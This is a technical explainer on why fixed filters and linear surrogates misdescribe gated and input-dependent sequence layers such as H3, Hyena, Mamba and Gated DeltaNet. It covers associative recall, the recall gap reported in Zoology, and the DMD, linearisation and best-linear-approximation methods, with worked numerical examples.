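
| | v_0 | v_1 | v_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_0 | q_0 h_0 k_0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_1 | q_1 h_1 k_0 | q_1 h_0 k_1 | 0 |
| y_2 | q_2 h_2 k_0 | q_2 h_1 k_1 | q_2 h_0 k_2 |

Massaroli and colleagues write this matrix as M_q T_h M_k. M_q and M_k are diagonal matrices of the gates q and k. T_h is a Toeplitz matrix, so each of its diagonals repeats a single number, the filter weight for one lag. A fixed linear layer has only T_h. The gate k_j scales column j and so sets how strongly position j enters the memory, while q_i scales row i and sets how much of the memory reaches output i.

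Some combinations of weights don't depend on the gates. If w_{t,s} is the weight of v_s in y_t, then (w_{1,0} w_{2,1}) / (w_{1,1} w_{2,0}) = h_1²/(h_0 h_2) on any text where the gates are not zero, because every q and k cancels.

For a filter with a single mode, this ratio is 1 for any eigenvalue, so gates can imitate or undo the mode's decay. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, an input from 50 steps back keeps about 0.5% of its weight. If its gate k was 200 times as large as the present token's, the two inputs still have about equal weight. A half-life computed from h therefore reflects the relative weight of inputs only when their gates are similar.

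### A third-order polynomial

With the gates held at their values on one text, the layer is linear in v. But q, k and v all come from the input, so each term of the output multiplies three input values. Massaroli and colleagues describe the layer as a third-order polynomial of its input. The simplest case has one channel with q, k and v all equal to the input u:

y_t = u_t (h_0 u_t² + h_1 u_(t-1)² + h_2 u_(t-2)² + …)

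A single 1 followed by zeros reveals the whole filter of a linear layer, but this block outputs only h_0 followed by zeros. The filter still responds at later steps, but the gate q is zero there. If a second 1 arrives at step 10, the output at that step is h_0 + h_10. If the block were linear, that output would be the sum of its responses to each 1 alone, which is just h_0. The extra h_10 appears only when both inputs are present, so no single filter from input to output can describe the block.

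This small layer also loses the sign of its inputs, because it stores their squares. Replacing the first 1 with −1 leaves the output at step 10 unchanged. In a real block, k and v usually mix several channels in different ways, so their product can keep a sign. Constants added to q, k or v create terms of lower order. Two such layers in a row, with only linear maps between them, give a polynomial of order nine. Gates that pass through a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid are not polynomials, but the matrix form still holds.

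### New frequencies

A fixed linear layer can only strengthen, weaken or shift the waves in its input. A product creates new ones:

cos a × cos b = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b)

Suppose k is a wave at 0.20 cycles per step and v is a wave at 0.23. Their product contains only waves at 0.03 and 0.43. If the filter h passes only frequencies below 0.05, the wave at 0.03 survives. If q is also a wave at 0.20, multiplying by q turns the surviving wave into two, at 0.17 and 0.23. The layer outputs these two waves even though its filter blocks both input frequencies, so someone who looked only at the filter's frequency response would wrongly expect no output.

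When k and v oscillate together, their difference frequency is zero and their product has a constant part. A low-pass filter after the product can therefore keep a long record of how often a fast pattern occurred. The frequency response of h still describes the step between the two products. Using it requires recording kv on real text and comparing the response with the spectrum of kv rather than that of the layer's input.

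### A lookup in H3

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, designed H3 around tasks that earlier state-space layers did badly. One was associative recall. After "A 2 B 3 A", for example, the answer is 2, the value that followed A. The layer computes

y = q × diag(shift(k) × v)

where shift and diag are two state-space layers with fixed parameters. The matrix A of the first moves each entry of the state down by one place, so the state lists the most recent inputs. The second has a diagonal A and can hold information over the whole sequence.

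Fu and colleagues give explicit weights that solve the task. The shift layer delays its input by one token, and the diagonal layer has eigenvalues of 1, so it adds up everything it receives. Each key has its own head. In the head for A, k and q are 1 when the token is A and 0 otherwise. The table treats the values as plain numbers.

| Signal in the head for A | A | 2 | B | 3 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
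| k | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k, one token later | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Product of the two | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shifted key is 1 only at the token right after an A, so the first product passes the 2 to the sum and zeroes out the 3. The sum holds the 2 until the second A, where the last product passes it to the output. The head for B has stored the 3 by then, but its q is zero at the last token, so it adds nothing to the output.

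On its own, one filter recalls the last token and the other keeps everything. Each filter has the same eigenvalues in the head for A as in the head for B, and neither contains any information about keys. The gates do the lookup. If the two heads exchanged their q signals, the layer would answer a question about A with the value of B, even though the filters hadn't changed.

The construction also shows what fixed filters can't do. If "A 2" occurs twice, the sum is 4. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each value as two binary digits. A repeated pair then gives a multiple of the right code, which a later nonlinear step can convert back. Their task gives each key only one value per sequence. If A later took the value 3, the sum would mix both values, because this layer, unlike Gated DeltaNet, can't erase an entry.

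With these weights, H3 can perform the lookup, though a trained model may do it in another way. Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on the same kind of task, with 10 different tokens and sequences of length 20. H3 scored 99.8%, attention 100%, S4D 86.0%, and Gated State Spaces, an earlier gated design, 78.0%. Guessing would score 25%. So a gate alone is not enough, and its place in the layer probably matters.

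H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a Transformer. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 closed most of the gap with Transformers in language modelling before selective layers existed.

### The limits of a single channel

*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) calls a matrix "separable" if it is a diagonal matrix times a Toeplitz matrix times a diagonal matrix, and states that gated Hyena computes exactly this class. In the proof, multiplying out the layer for one channel shows that the weight from position j to position i is the product of a filter weight, a factor that depends only on token i, and a factor that depends only on token j. The gates may use any function that acts on each position separately.

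The printed proof shows that every gated Hyena channel gives a separable matrix, but not that gated Hyena can produce every separable matrix. With a sigmoid output gate it can't, because a sigmoid is always positive. For example, no positive gate can produce the matrix of a filter of ones whose rows have the factors 1, 1 and −1. The theorem's matrix also includes the value v in the factor for token j, while the matrix of Massaroli and colleagues keeps v outside. A large entry in the theorem's matrix may therefore come from a large value rather than from a gate that selected it.

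The direction that the proof does establish limits what one channel can look up. Consider the sequence "A 2 B 3 B A", where the model should answer 3 after the second B and 2 after the second A. The output at the second A must depend on the 2, so the gate k at the 2 can't be zero. The output at the second B must depend on the 3, so the gate q there can't be zero either. But the output at the second B must not depend on the 2, which is three steps back. Since both gates are nonzero, this requires h_3 = 0. In "A 2 B 3 A", the 2 is also three steps before the second A, but there the output must depend on it, so h_3 can't be zero. No fixed filter satisfies both conditions, regardless of how the gates depend on the text.

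H3 avoids the conflict by using more channels. The head for A never stores the 3, so it can keep a filter of ones and read at any distance. An H3 head stores the product of each key entry with each value entry. If all these products pass through the same filter, the weight from position j to position i is h_(i−j) times the inner product of query i and key j. The matrix of these inner products is a sum of separable matrices, one for each key entry. A head can therefore compare tokens by content, but it needs enough entries to tell the keys apart.

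HyenaND, which the 2026 paper introduces for images and volumes as well as sequences, adapts its filter to each input. It computes a summary of the whole input and uses it to adjust the network that generates the filter. The paper tested recall on a sequence of 4,096 pixels containing four small images, each marked with a colour. Given one colour, the model had to reproduce the matching image. The mean squared error was 0.0062 for HyenaND, 0.0065 for a Mamba model that read the sequence in both directions, and 0.284 for always predicting the average. Each input in this test has only one question, so the filter can adapt to it. A text with many questions can still require the same lag to be both open and closed. The filter also can't depend on the whole input when a model predicts text token by token, because the later tokens aren't available yet.

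### The recall gap in Zoology

On the small recall tasks, gated convolutions looked nearly as good as attention. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) tested this on real text in *Zoology*, training 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on The Pile. They looked separately at tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a text that mentions Tim Rice twice. To exclude phrases a model could have memorised, they counted only pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives the perplexity of models with about 360 million parameters.

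| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |

The ungated model predicted recall tokens no better than other tokens, so it got almost no benefit from having seen the pair before. On recall tokens, Hyena closed about two thirds of the gap in log perplexity between the ungated model and attention. Hyena differs from the ungated model mainly in its gates, though it also has short convolutions. Averaged over the gated models, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the overall gap to attention. Scaling up Hyena did not close the gap on these tokens. A 70-million-parameter attention model had a perplexity of 2.41 on them, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times its size.

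The measure is only a rough indicator of lookup, because a model that raises the probability of every word it has already seen would also do better on these tokens without matching any key.

Arora and colleagues also designed a harder version of the synthetic task to bring it closer to real language. It has many questions per sequence instead of one and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved it at every sequence length from 64 to 512. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. This fits Fu and colleagues' construction, which needs another head for every key.

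The width requirement comes from using few layers. Arora and colleagues prove that a stack of simple gated convolutions can solve the task with fixed filters if its depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the sequence length. They also prove that a constant number of layers is enough if the filter can depend on the input and the number of different distances between questions and answers is limited. This input-dependent filter has a peak at the distance to the matching key.

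A third remedy is to add a little attention. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a gated convolution model and applied them only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, and overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the attention model's 9.44. Applying attention at random positions instead did not help. Later language models used both approaches, in selective layers and in hybrids.

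The gap does not appear in every kind of data. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators* compares billion-parameter models on DNA from microbial communities, with three training runs for each design. Hyena without attention had an average perplexity of 2.83, and the Transformer had 2.92. Adding two attention layers lowered Hyena's perplexity to 2.77, but this improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DNA has only four letters, and therefore only 16 possible pairs of neighbouring letters, so it lacks the rare pairs that caused most of the gap in *Zoology*. This may explain part of the difference.

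### Selection without product gates

A block can select tokens by content even without explicit gates. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, consider fixed filters between ordinary neural networks that process each position separately. These networks can approximate a product, because xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² and a small network can approximate squaring.

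Their central result concerns a sequence in which every position has a key and a value, and the last position also has a query. If one key's inner product with the query exceeds every other key's by at least δ, then there is a fixed convolution, with one network before it and one after it, whose last output is as close as desired to that key's value. The size of the networks grows only with a power of the logarithm of the sequence length, but it also grows with powers of 1/δ, so nearly equal matches require larger networks. The filter alone could not do this, since its weights are the same for every query.

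Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that two such layers are enough for associative recall, with widths, depths and numbers of non-zero weights of order log¹³ of the vocabulary size. An earlier bound for Hyena grows as the square root of the vocabulary size times the square of its logarithm. With natural logarithms and all unstated constants set to 1, the new bound is smaller only for vocabularies beyond roughly 10⁴⁴ tokens, far larger than any real one. For 8,192 tokens, the new bound is about 2.6 trillion and the earlier one about 7,300. Both are upper limits, so a real model may need far fewer weights, but the theorem is no reason to expect an efficient solution at practical sizes.

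The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a solution, as Nishikawa and Suzuki acknowledge. Fu and colleagues' S4D models also had networks between their filters, but reached only 86% on a vocabulary of 10 tokens. Still, the theorem means that a block's behaviour can't necessarily be read from its filters, even if the block has no gates.

Nishikawa and Suzuki also tested a pretrained Hyena model that classifies DNA sequences. They took one correctly classified sequence and masked its letters one at a time, always choosing the letter whose masking hurt the prediction least. The model still classified the sequence correctly with most letters masked. Accuracy fell when they masked the same positions in other sequences, so they conclude that the model selects important tokens according to the input.

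The test can't establish this, because a linear classifier with fixed weights could give the same result. The procedure keeps the positions whose letters support the right answer in the chosen sequence, and other sequences have different letters there. Their trained models for associative recall are better evidence, because that task requires reading different positions for different questions. Heat maps of token importance highlighted much the same tokens for these models as for Transformers. A similar check on DNA would change a few letters and measure whether the importance of the unchanged ones shifts, which can't happen in a linear classifier.

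## Linear models fitted to a nonlinear layer

A researcher can fit a linear model to a whole Hyena or Mamba layer and read a filter, eigenvalues or a frequency response from it, even though no fixed filter describes the whole layer. Unlike Laughing Hyena's fit to a filter alone, this fit depends on the inputs used, so one layer can have many linear models. Three fitting methods are common.

| Method | What it computes | Data needed | Where it is valid |
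|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearisation | Derivatives of the layer at one state and input | The layer's equations and one operating point | Close to that point |
| Best linear approximation | The filter with the smallest mean squared error in the output | Long recordings of inputs and outputs | On average, for inputs with the same statistics |
| Dynamic mode decomposition | The matrix that best maps each state to the next | Recorded states | On average, for states and inputs like those recorded |

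### A layer that multiplies neighbouring inputs

A layer with the output y_t = u_t u_(t-1) has to remember one past input. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the least-squares weight at lag k is the average of y_t u_(t-k). At every lag, this product contains at least one input that appears only once, so its average is zero. The best linear model is therefore zero, and someone relying on that model would wrongly conclude that the layer has no memory.

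Now give the inputs a mean of 1 and keep the variance at 1. Writing u_t = 1 + e_t gives

y_t = 1 + e_t + e_(t-1) + e_t e_(t-1)

The last term is uncorrelated with each individual input, so a linear fit can't capture any of it. The fit has a constant and a weight of 1 at lags 0 and 1. The two linear terms have a combined variance of 2 and the product term has a variance of 1, so the fit explains two thirds of the output's variance. For inputs with mean m and variance σ², both weights equal m and the explained share is 2m²/(2m² + σ²).

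| Mean of input | Variance of input | Weight at lags 0 and 1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |

The layer is the same in every row. The surrogate describes the layer together with its input distribution.

The simple gated block with q, k and v all equal to the input behaves similarly. With independent Gaussian inputs of mean 0 and variance σ², its best linear fit has a single weight, σ²(3h_0 + h_1 + h_2 + …), at lag 0, so the surrogate again shows no memory. If the inputs have mean m, the weight at each lag k above zero is 2m²h_k, and the fit recovers the filter's shape at those lags. Adding the same constant m to q, k and v has the same effect.

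### Derivatives at an operating point

Let the layer update its state by x_t = f(x_(t-1), u_t) and compute its output as y_t = g(x_(t-1), u_t). Near a chosen state and input, small changes approximately follow a linear recurrence:

δx_t = A δx_(t-1) + B δu_t

δy_t = C δx_(t-1) + D δu_t

Here A = ∂f/∂x, B = ∂f/∂u, C = ∂g/∂x and D = ∂g/∂u are Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) evaluated at the operating point. For the product layer, the state is the previous input, so at a constant input m, A = 0, B = 1, C = m and D = m. This gives weights of m at lags 0 and 1, the same as the least-squares fit. At zero input, the linear model gives no response.

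This method follows earlier work on recurrent networks, older sequence models whose state passes through a nonlinear function at each step. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) restates a procedure that Sussillo and Barak published in 2013. The procedure keeps the trained weights fixed, gives the network no input and searches for fixed points, which are states that hardly change from one step to the next. A changes as the state moves, but at a fixed point it is the same at every step, so its eigenvalues can be converted to time constants in the usual way.

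Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the procedure to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM (a gated recurrent network) trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 fixed points along a curve. Positive words pushed the state one way along it, negative words the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average review had about 175 words. To find out what the slowest mode stores, they multiplied its left eigenvector by B and a word's vector. The product measures how strongly that word writes to the mode, which is the writing half of a residue.

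The linear model was accurate for one step at a time. It predicted the next state with an error of around 10% when it started from the true state and used derivatives from the nearest fixed point. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. But a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the failure of a linearised layer doesn't prove that its task needs a nonlinear layer.

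Linearising at a single fixed point can also miss how the network handles context. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The study linearised a trained GRU, another gated network, at fixed points near the states that each word produces. Both linearisations had a slow mode that adds up sentiment and faster modes whose timescales matched how long the word's effect lasts. Tasks with more classes need more slow directions. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the stable states for N classes form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

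Far from the operating point, the eigenvalues can mispredict even stability. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 50 units on simple logical operations such as AND and XOR. Many had eigenvalues above 1 when linearised around zero, which predicts activity that grows without limit. Their activity actually settled at a constant level or oscillated, because each unit's tanh function flattens large signals. Networks with quite different eigenvalues also solved the same task.

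Echo state networks show the same dependence on the operating point with less mathematics. Training leaves their random recurrent weights alone and adjusts only a linear readout. Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, write the update as

x_t = (1 − c)x_(t-1) + cσ(Wx_(t-1) + Uu_t + b)

where c sets how much of the state each step replaces and σ is a function such as tanh. Consider one unit with c = 1 and W = 0.98. When the argument of tanh is 0, its slope is 1, so A = 0.98 and the time constant is 49.5 steps. When the argument is 1, the slope is 0.42, so A = 0.41 and the time constant is 1.1 steps. A strong input therefore shortens the unit's memory for as long as it lasts.

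Singh and Raman also use a bound that holds at every operating point. Let L be the steepest slope of σ. If (1 − c) + c‖W‖L is below 1, the distance between two runs with the same inputs but different starting states is multiplied by at most this factor at each step. For the single unit the factor is 0.98, so its memory fades with a time constant of at most 49.5 steps. This bound covers all inputs, but it can be much too loose for the inputs that actually occur.

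### The best linear approximation

Engineers who study machines and circuits often fit linear models to systems they know to be nonlinear. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, define the best linear approximation as the filter that minimises the mean squared difference between its output and the system's output. After subtracting the means of both signals, its frequency response is

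H(θ) = S_yu(θ) / S_uu(θ)

S_uu is the power spectrum of the input. S_yu is the cross-spectrum, the average of the output's Fourier transform times the complex conjugate of the input's. When the inputs are independent from step to step, the formula reduces to the covariance of y_t and u_(t-k) divided by the variance of the input.

A layer with many channels needs a matrix at each frequency, which takes more data to estimate. With 128 input channels and 100 lags, each output channel has 12,800 weights, so the recording must contain many more than 12,800 positions.

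Schoukens and colleagues note that with zero-mean Gaussian inputs, only odd-order terms contribute to the approximation. This is why the product of two inputs disappeared from the fit while the third-order gated block left one weight. The approximation can also recover the true dynamics in one case. If a Gaussian signal passes through a linear filter, then a function that acts on each step separately, and then another linear filter, the fit is the product of the two filters' frequency responses, multiplied by a constant. Two single-channel S4D layers with an activation function between them have this form, but gated layers do not, and the signals inside a trained network may not be Gaussian.

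The fitted linear model depends on the shape of the input distribution, even when the system has no memory. Schoukens and colleagues fit a straight line through the origin to y = arctan(u), which is steep near zero and flat further out. Gaussian inputs cluster around zero and give a steeper line than a sine wave, whose values are mostly near its extremes. The Jacobian at zero would give a slope of 1 regardless of the inputs.

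A common remedy is to fit the model with small inputs, where the system is closest to linear. This brings the fit closer to the Jacobian, but it may describe a range in which the layer seldom operates. *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data* (2025) notes that random inputs and noise can still push a system's state into a nonlinear region.

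### Checks on the fit

The simplest check is to measure error on held-out inputs, but the result depends on the distribution of those inputs. The fit for inputs with mean 1 and variance 1 is y_t ≈ u_t + u_(t-1) − 1. On new inputs from the same distribution, it explains two thirds of the variance, as before. On inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, its error is (u_t − 1)(u_(t-1) − 1), which has a mean square of 4. The output's mean square is 1, so always predicting zero would be more accurate.

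Schoukens and colleagues saw the same failure in an electronic circuit that imitates a spring that stiffens as it stretches. A linear model reproduced the circuit's output reasonably well, but its errors became very large once the input exceeded the range used to fit it.

Refitting the surrogate on other inputs shows how much it changes with the input. When engineers shook the wing of an F-16 harder, the resonance near 7 Hz in the fitted response moved to a lower frequency. For a language model, one could refit on prose, code and lists, and at several input sizes. Eigenvalues that stay the same across these conditions are more likely to be properties of the layer than of a particular kind of text.

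The usual tests on residuals, the errors left after the fit, can miss the nonlinearity. In the product example, the residual e_t e_(t-1) is uncorrelated with the inputs and with its own past, so it looks like random noise even though the inputs determine it completely. Standard uncertainty formulas are also unreliable because they assume that the noise is independent of the input. For y = u³ with Gaussian inputs, Schoukens and colleagues show that the variance of the fitted weight between experiments is seven times what those formulas predict. Repeating the fit on separate stretches of text gives a more reliable range.

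Coherence locates the unexplained part by frequency. It is the share of output power at each frequency that a linear model can explain:

γ²(θ) = |S_yu(θ)|² / (S_uu(θ) S_yy(θ))

where S_yy is the power spectrum of the output. For the product layer with mean 1 and variance 1, this equals (2 + 2 cos θ)/(3 + 2 cos θ).

| Frequency (cycles per step) | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
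| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The linear surrogate therefore describes slow changes in the input fairly well but does not capture the fastest ones at all. With mean 0, the coherence is zero at every frequency. The layer may still use the past, but no linear model of its output can show how.

In a physical system, noise also lowers the coherence. A trained layer's calculation is almost free of noise, so low coherence points to a nonlinearity or to inputs that the fit left out, such as other channels. Estimating coherence requires many separate segments of data, because a single segment always gives a coherence of 1, and P segments give about 1/P even when the two signals are unrelated.

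Schoukens and colleagues also describe a test that separates nonlinear terms by order. The input is a sum of waves at odd multiples of a base frequency, with a few of those multiples left out. Second-order terms can produce only even multiples, because the sum or difference of two odd numbers is even. Third-order terms produce odd multiples, including the omitted ones. All of the product layer's output would be at even multiples, which would reveal the hidden multiplication. A researcher could feed such waves into a trained layer, but the layer might respond differently to them than to text.

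### Fitting each state to the next

The third method needs no outputs. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X and their successors in the same order in X′. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) then finds the matrix K that minimises the squared error of x_(t+1) ≈ Kx_t:

K = X′X†

where X† is the pseudoinverse of X. In practice, most versions first reduce the states to a smaller number of principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The eigenvalues of K then give time constants and frequencies.

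Adding coordinates can make a nonlinear system closer to linear. Suppose one state entry follows p_(t+1) = 0.9p_t and another follows s_(t+1) = 0.5s_t + p_t². No 2 × 2 matrix describes this pair. With a third coordinate w = p², the update becomes exactly linear, because w_(t+1) = 0.81w_t and s_(t+1) = 0.5s_t + w_t. The new eigenvalue 0.81 is the square of 0.9, so it doesn't represent another memory in the layer.

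The Koopman operator extends this idea to all functions of the state. It is always linear but usually infinite-dimensional, and *Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory* (2024) notes that in general no finite set of functions captures it exactly. *ReLaX* (2025) warns that DMD can also produce spurious eigenvalues when the system is complex.

Leaving the inputs out of the fit causes a more basic problem. Consider a linear layer with x_t = 0.5x_(t-1) + u_t, whose true time constant is 1.4 steps. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the best state-to-state fit has an eigenvalue of 0.966. This gives a time constant of 28.5 steps, most of which comes from the persistence of the input. Fitting x_t ≈ Kx_(t-1) + Lu_t instead gives the correct value of 0.5. *Learning Koopman Invariant Subspaces for Dynamic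 Mode Decomposition* (2017) mentions such extensions for systems with control signals.

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, applied the method to trained recurrent networks and deliberately left out the inputs. They recorded the states of a GRU on 64 film reviews, each padded to 1,000 steps. The fitted matrix had four eigenvalues with magnitudes above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. These correspond to time constants of about 10,000, 285 and 172 steps. Naiman and Azencot report a memory horizon of over 800 steps for all four, measured as the time a mode takes to shrink to 1%, which is 4.6 time constants.

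They link two of the four modes to positive words, the other two to negative words, and a further mode to phrases such as "not bad". The visualisations support this for individual reviews, but their numerical check is weaker. When they passed only one pair of modes to the output layer, all 64 reviews scored on the same side of the decision threshold, and when they passed only the other pair, all scored on the opposite side. But a constant offset in each pair would have the same effect. The long time constants may also partly reflect the data. Fewer than 2% of reviews in the collection reach 800 words, so nearly all the sequences contain long stretches of padding.

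The fitted matrix led to the same classification as the network in over 99% of reviews, and in over 97% of cases for a second network that detects abnormal heartbeats. Each prediction starts from the true previous state, which already contains almost everything the network has read, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a close match than it may seem. The relative errors in the predicted state, 0.095 for reviews and 0.0056 for heartbeats, are ratios of squares. Their square roots give typical errors of about 31% and 7%, which can be compared with the roughly 10% for the linearised LSTM.

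### The same fit across transformer layers

Such one-step errors would be easier to judge alongside the error from simply copying the previous state. Kayal and Dashti (2026) include this comparison in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*. They apply DMD across a Transformer's layers, so the next state is the same prompt's hidden state one layer higher. For each of 57 school and professional subjects, they fitted a single matrix to all 36 layer transitions of Qwen2.5-3B on 100 prompts.

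The average error was 18% of the size of the next state. On the five subjects used for comparison, the fitted matrix had an error of 19.0%, and copying the current state had an error of 24.5%. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from the residual path. The fit explained about 99% of the variance in layers 3 to 33, but only 73% in the last transition and none in the first. Variance here means squared size measured from zero, so a large component that all prompts share would also count as explained.

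Kayal and Dashti also tried adding nonlinear coordinates. The best version had an error of 64%, more than three times that of the plain linear fit, so adding such coordinates can make the surrogate worse. The dominant modes were still reproducible. Separate fits to two halves of a subject's prompts identified the same subject 97% of the time. These eigenvalues don't measure memory of earlier tokens, because each step goes from one layer to the next, not from one token to the next.

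### Mamba and Hyena layers

Few published studies seem to apply any of these three methods to a trained Mamba or Hyena layer. The closest work on Mamba, *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024), analyses the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks. It proves that this rate is never positive in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, so small differences don't grow exponentially. This result doesn't determine memory length, because it holds both for a state that fades at once and for one that never fades.

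*An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (2026) examines a trained S4D model, whose recurrence is already linear. The recurrence alone could separate sine waves 5 Hz apart, but separating more complex inputs also required the nonlinear steps after it.

Mamba is also difficult for linear methods. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains that each channel has its own time-varying recurrence, but all channels share the B and C computed from the current token. A linear model fitted to one channel alone therefore leaves out some of what controls that channel.

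A state-to-state fit would also average Mamba's token-by-token decays into one value per mode, although a researcher can record those decays directly. If a mode's new inputs are uncorrelated with its state, the fitted eigenvalue is the average of its decays, weighted by the square of the state. A mode whose decay switches between 0.999 and 0.1 would get a value between the two that the layer never used.

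## Eigenvalues that change with the input

In each channel of Mamba-1, the step size Δ_t depends on the token, and the layer multiplies state entry n by a decay of exp(Δ_t A_n), where A_n is a negative number fixed after training. With A_n = −1, a step of 0.01 gives a decay of 0.990 and a step of 5 gives 0.0067. The same entry can therefore have a time constant of 100 steps at one token and 0.2 steps at the next.

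### Memory as a product of decays

Every token after position j shrinks what the state holds from j, so the share left at position i is

exp(Δ_(j+1) A_n) × … × exp(Δ_i A_n) = exp(A_n (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i))

The contents of the state decay exponentially with the sum of the steps Δ, which grows quickly at some tokens and slowly at others. The number of tokens affects the decay only through this sum. Subtracting the running total of Δ at one position from the total at a later position therefore gives the sum that determines the decay between them.

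In Mamba-1, each channel has its own step size Δ_t, which all its state entries share. If a channel's values of A run from −1 to −16, its slowest entry has 16 times the time constant of its fastest, whatever the text. Mamba-2 has one step size and one value of A per head. Mamba-3 computes both the step size and A from the token, though Lahoti and colleagues found that making A depend on the token made no difference to performance. The exponents still sum over tokens, but each is now Δ_t A_t.

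Suppose A = −1 and a text has 99 tokens with Δ = 0.01, followed by one with Δ = 5. The average Δ is 0.0599. The table compares the true weight of an input from 50 steps back with its weight in a surrogate that uses this average at every token.

| Moment | True weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last token | 61% | 5% |
| After the last token | 0.4% | 5% |

Over all 100 tokens, the surrogate gives exactly the right value, 0.25% left, because its steps add up to the correct total. Its error is to spread a single reset evenly over the text. Averaging the decays instead of the steps gives 0.980 per token and 37% left after 50 tokens, which is also wrong at both moments.

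A large Δ also makes the layer write the current token more strongly into the state. With the same B_t and input, the last token enters the state 500 times as strongly as any of the others. A low eigenvalue at a token therefore means that the layer discards older contents and stores that token. The modes that the output uses also depend on B_t and C_t.

### When per-step eigenvalues can be multiplied

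The product formula works because Mamba's transitions are diagonal. Each state entry stays separate from the others, and the order of the tokens between two positions doesn't affect the product. More generally, per-step eigenvalues multiply mode by mode whenever all the transitions share one set of eigenvectors.

The delta rule in Gated DeltaNet breaks this condition, because its eigenvectors depend on the current key. Without the overall decay, and with β = 1 and a key k of length 1, the transition is I − kkᵀ. It erases the direction k and leaves everything at right angles to k unchanged, so in two dimensions its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. With two keys 60 degrees apart, the transitions are

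P_1 = [0, 0; 0, 1], P_2 = [0.75, −0.433; −0.433, 0.25]

P_2 P_1 = [0, −0.433; 0, 0.25]

The first step leaves the direction [0; 1] intact, and the second turns it into [−0.433; 0.25], so only a quarter remains along the original direction. The product has eigenvalues 0 and 0.25, although the largest eigenvalues of the two steps multiply to 1. If the two keys keep alternating, each further pair of steps leaves a quarter of what was left, so about a millionth remains after ten pairs.

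| Angle between the keys | Eigenvalues of each step | Eigenvalues of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 30° | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.75 |
| 60° | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

A histogram of per-step eigenvalues would look the same for all four rows. In Gated DeltaNet, the decays α_t can still be multiplied, because they scale the whole state. If the keys have length 1 and β is between 0 and 1, the product of the decays is an upper limit on how much survives, but the actual amount also depends on the keys and their order.

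With other matrices, a product can grow even when every step looks stable. The matrix [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and its transpose have only the eigenvalue 0.5, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.5.

### Eigenvalues across six architectures

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models*, a study revised in 2026, compared the eigenvalues of S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 and three kinds of attention. They state the case in which eigenvalues do multiply as an identity for the output:

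y_t = D_t u_t + Σ_j C_t V⁻¹ g_(t,j) V B_j u_j

The sum runs over inputs up to t. The diagonal matrix g_(t,j) holds the product of each mode's eigenvalues from step j + 1 to step t. V⁻¹ and V convert between the state and its modes. The proof adds one step at a time and cancels V against V⁻¹, as in the filter of a fixed layer.

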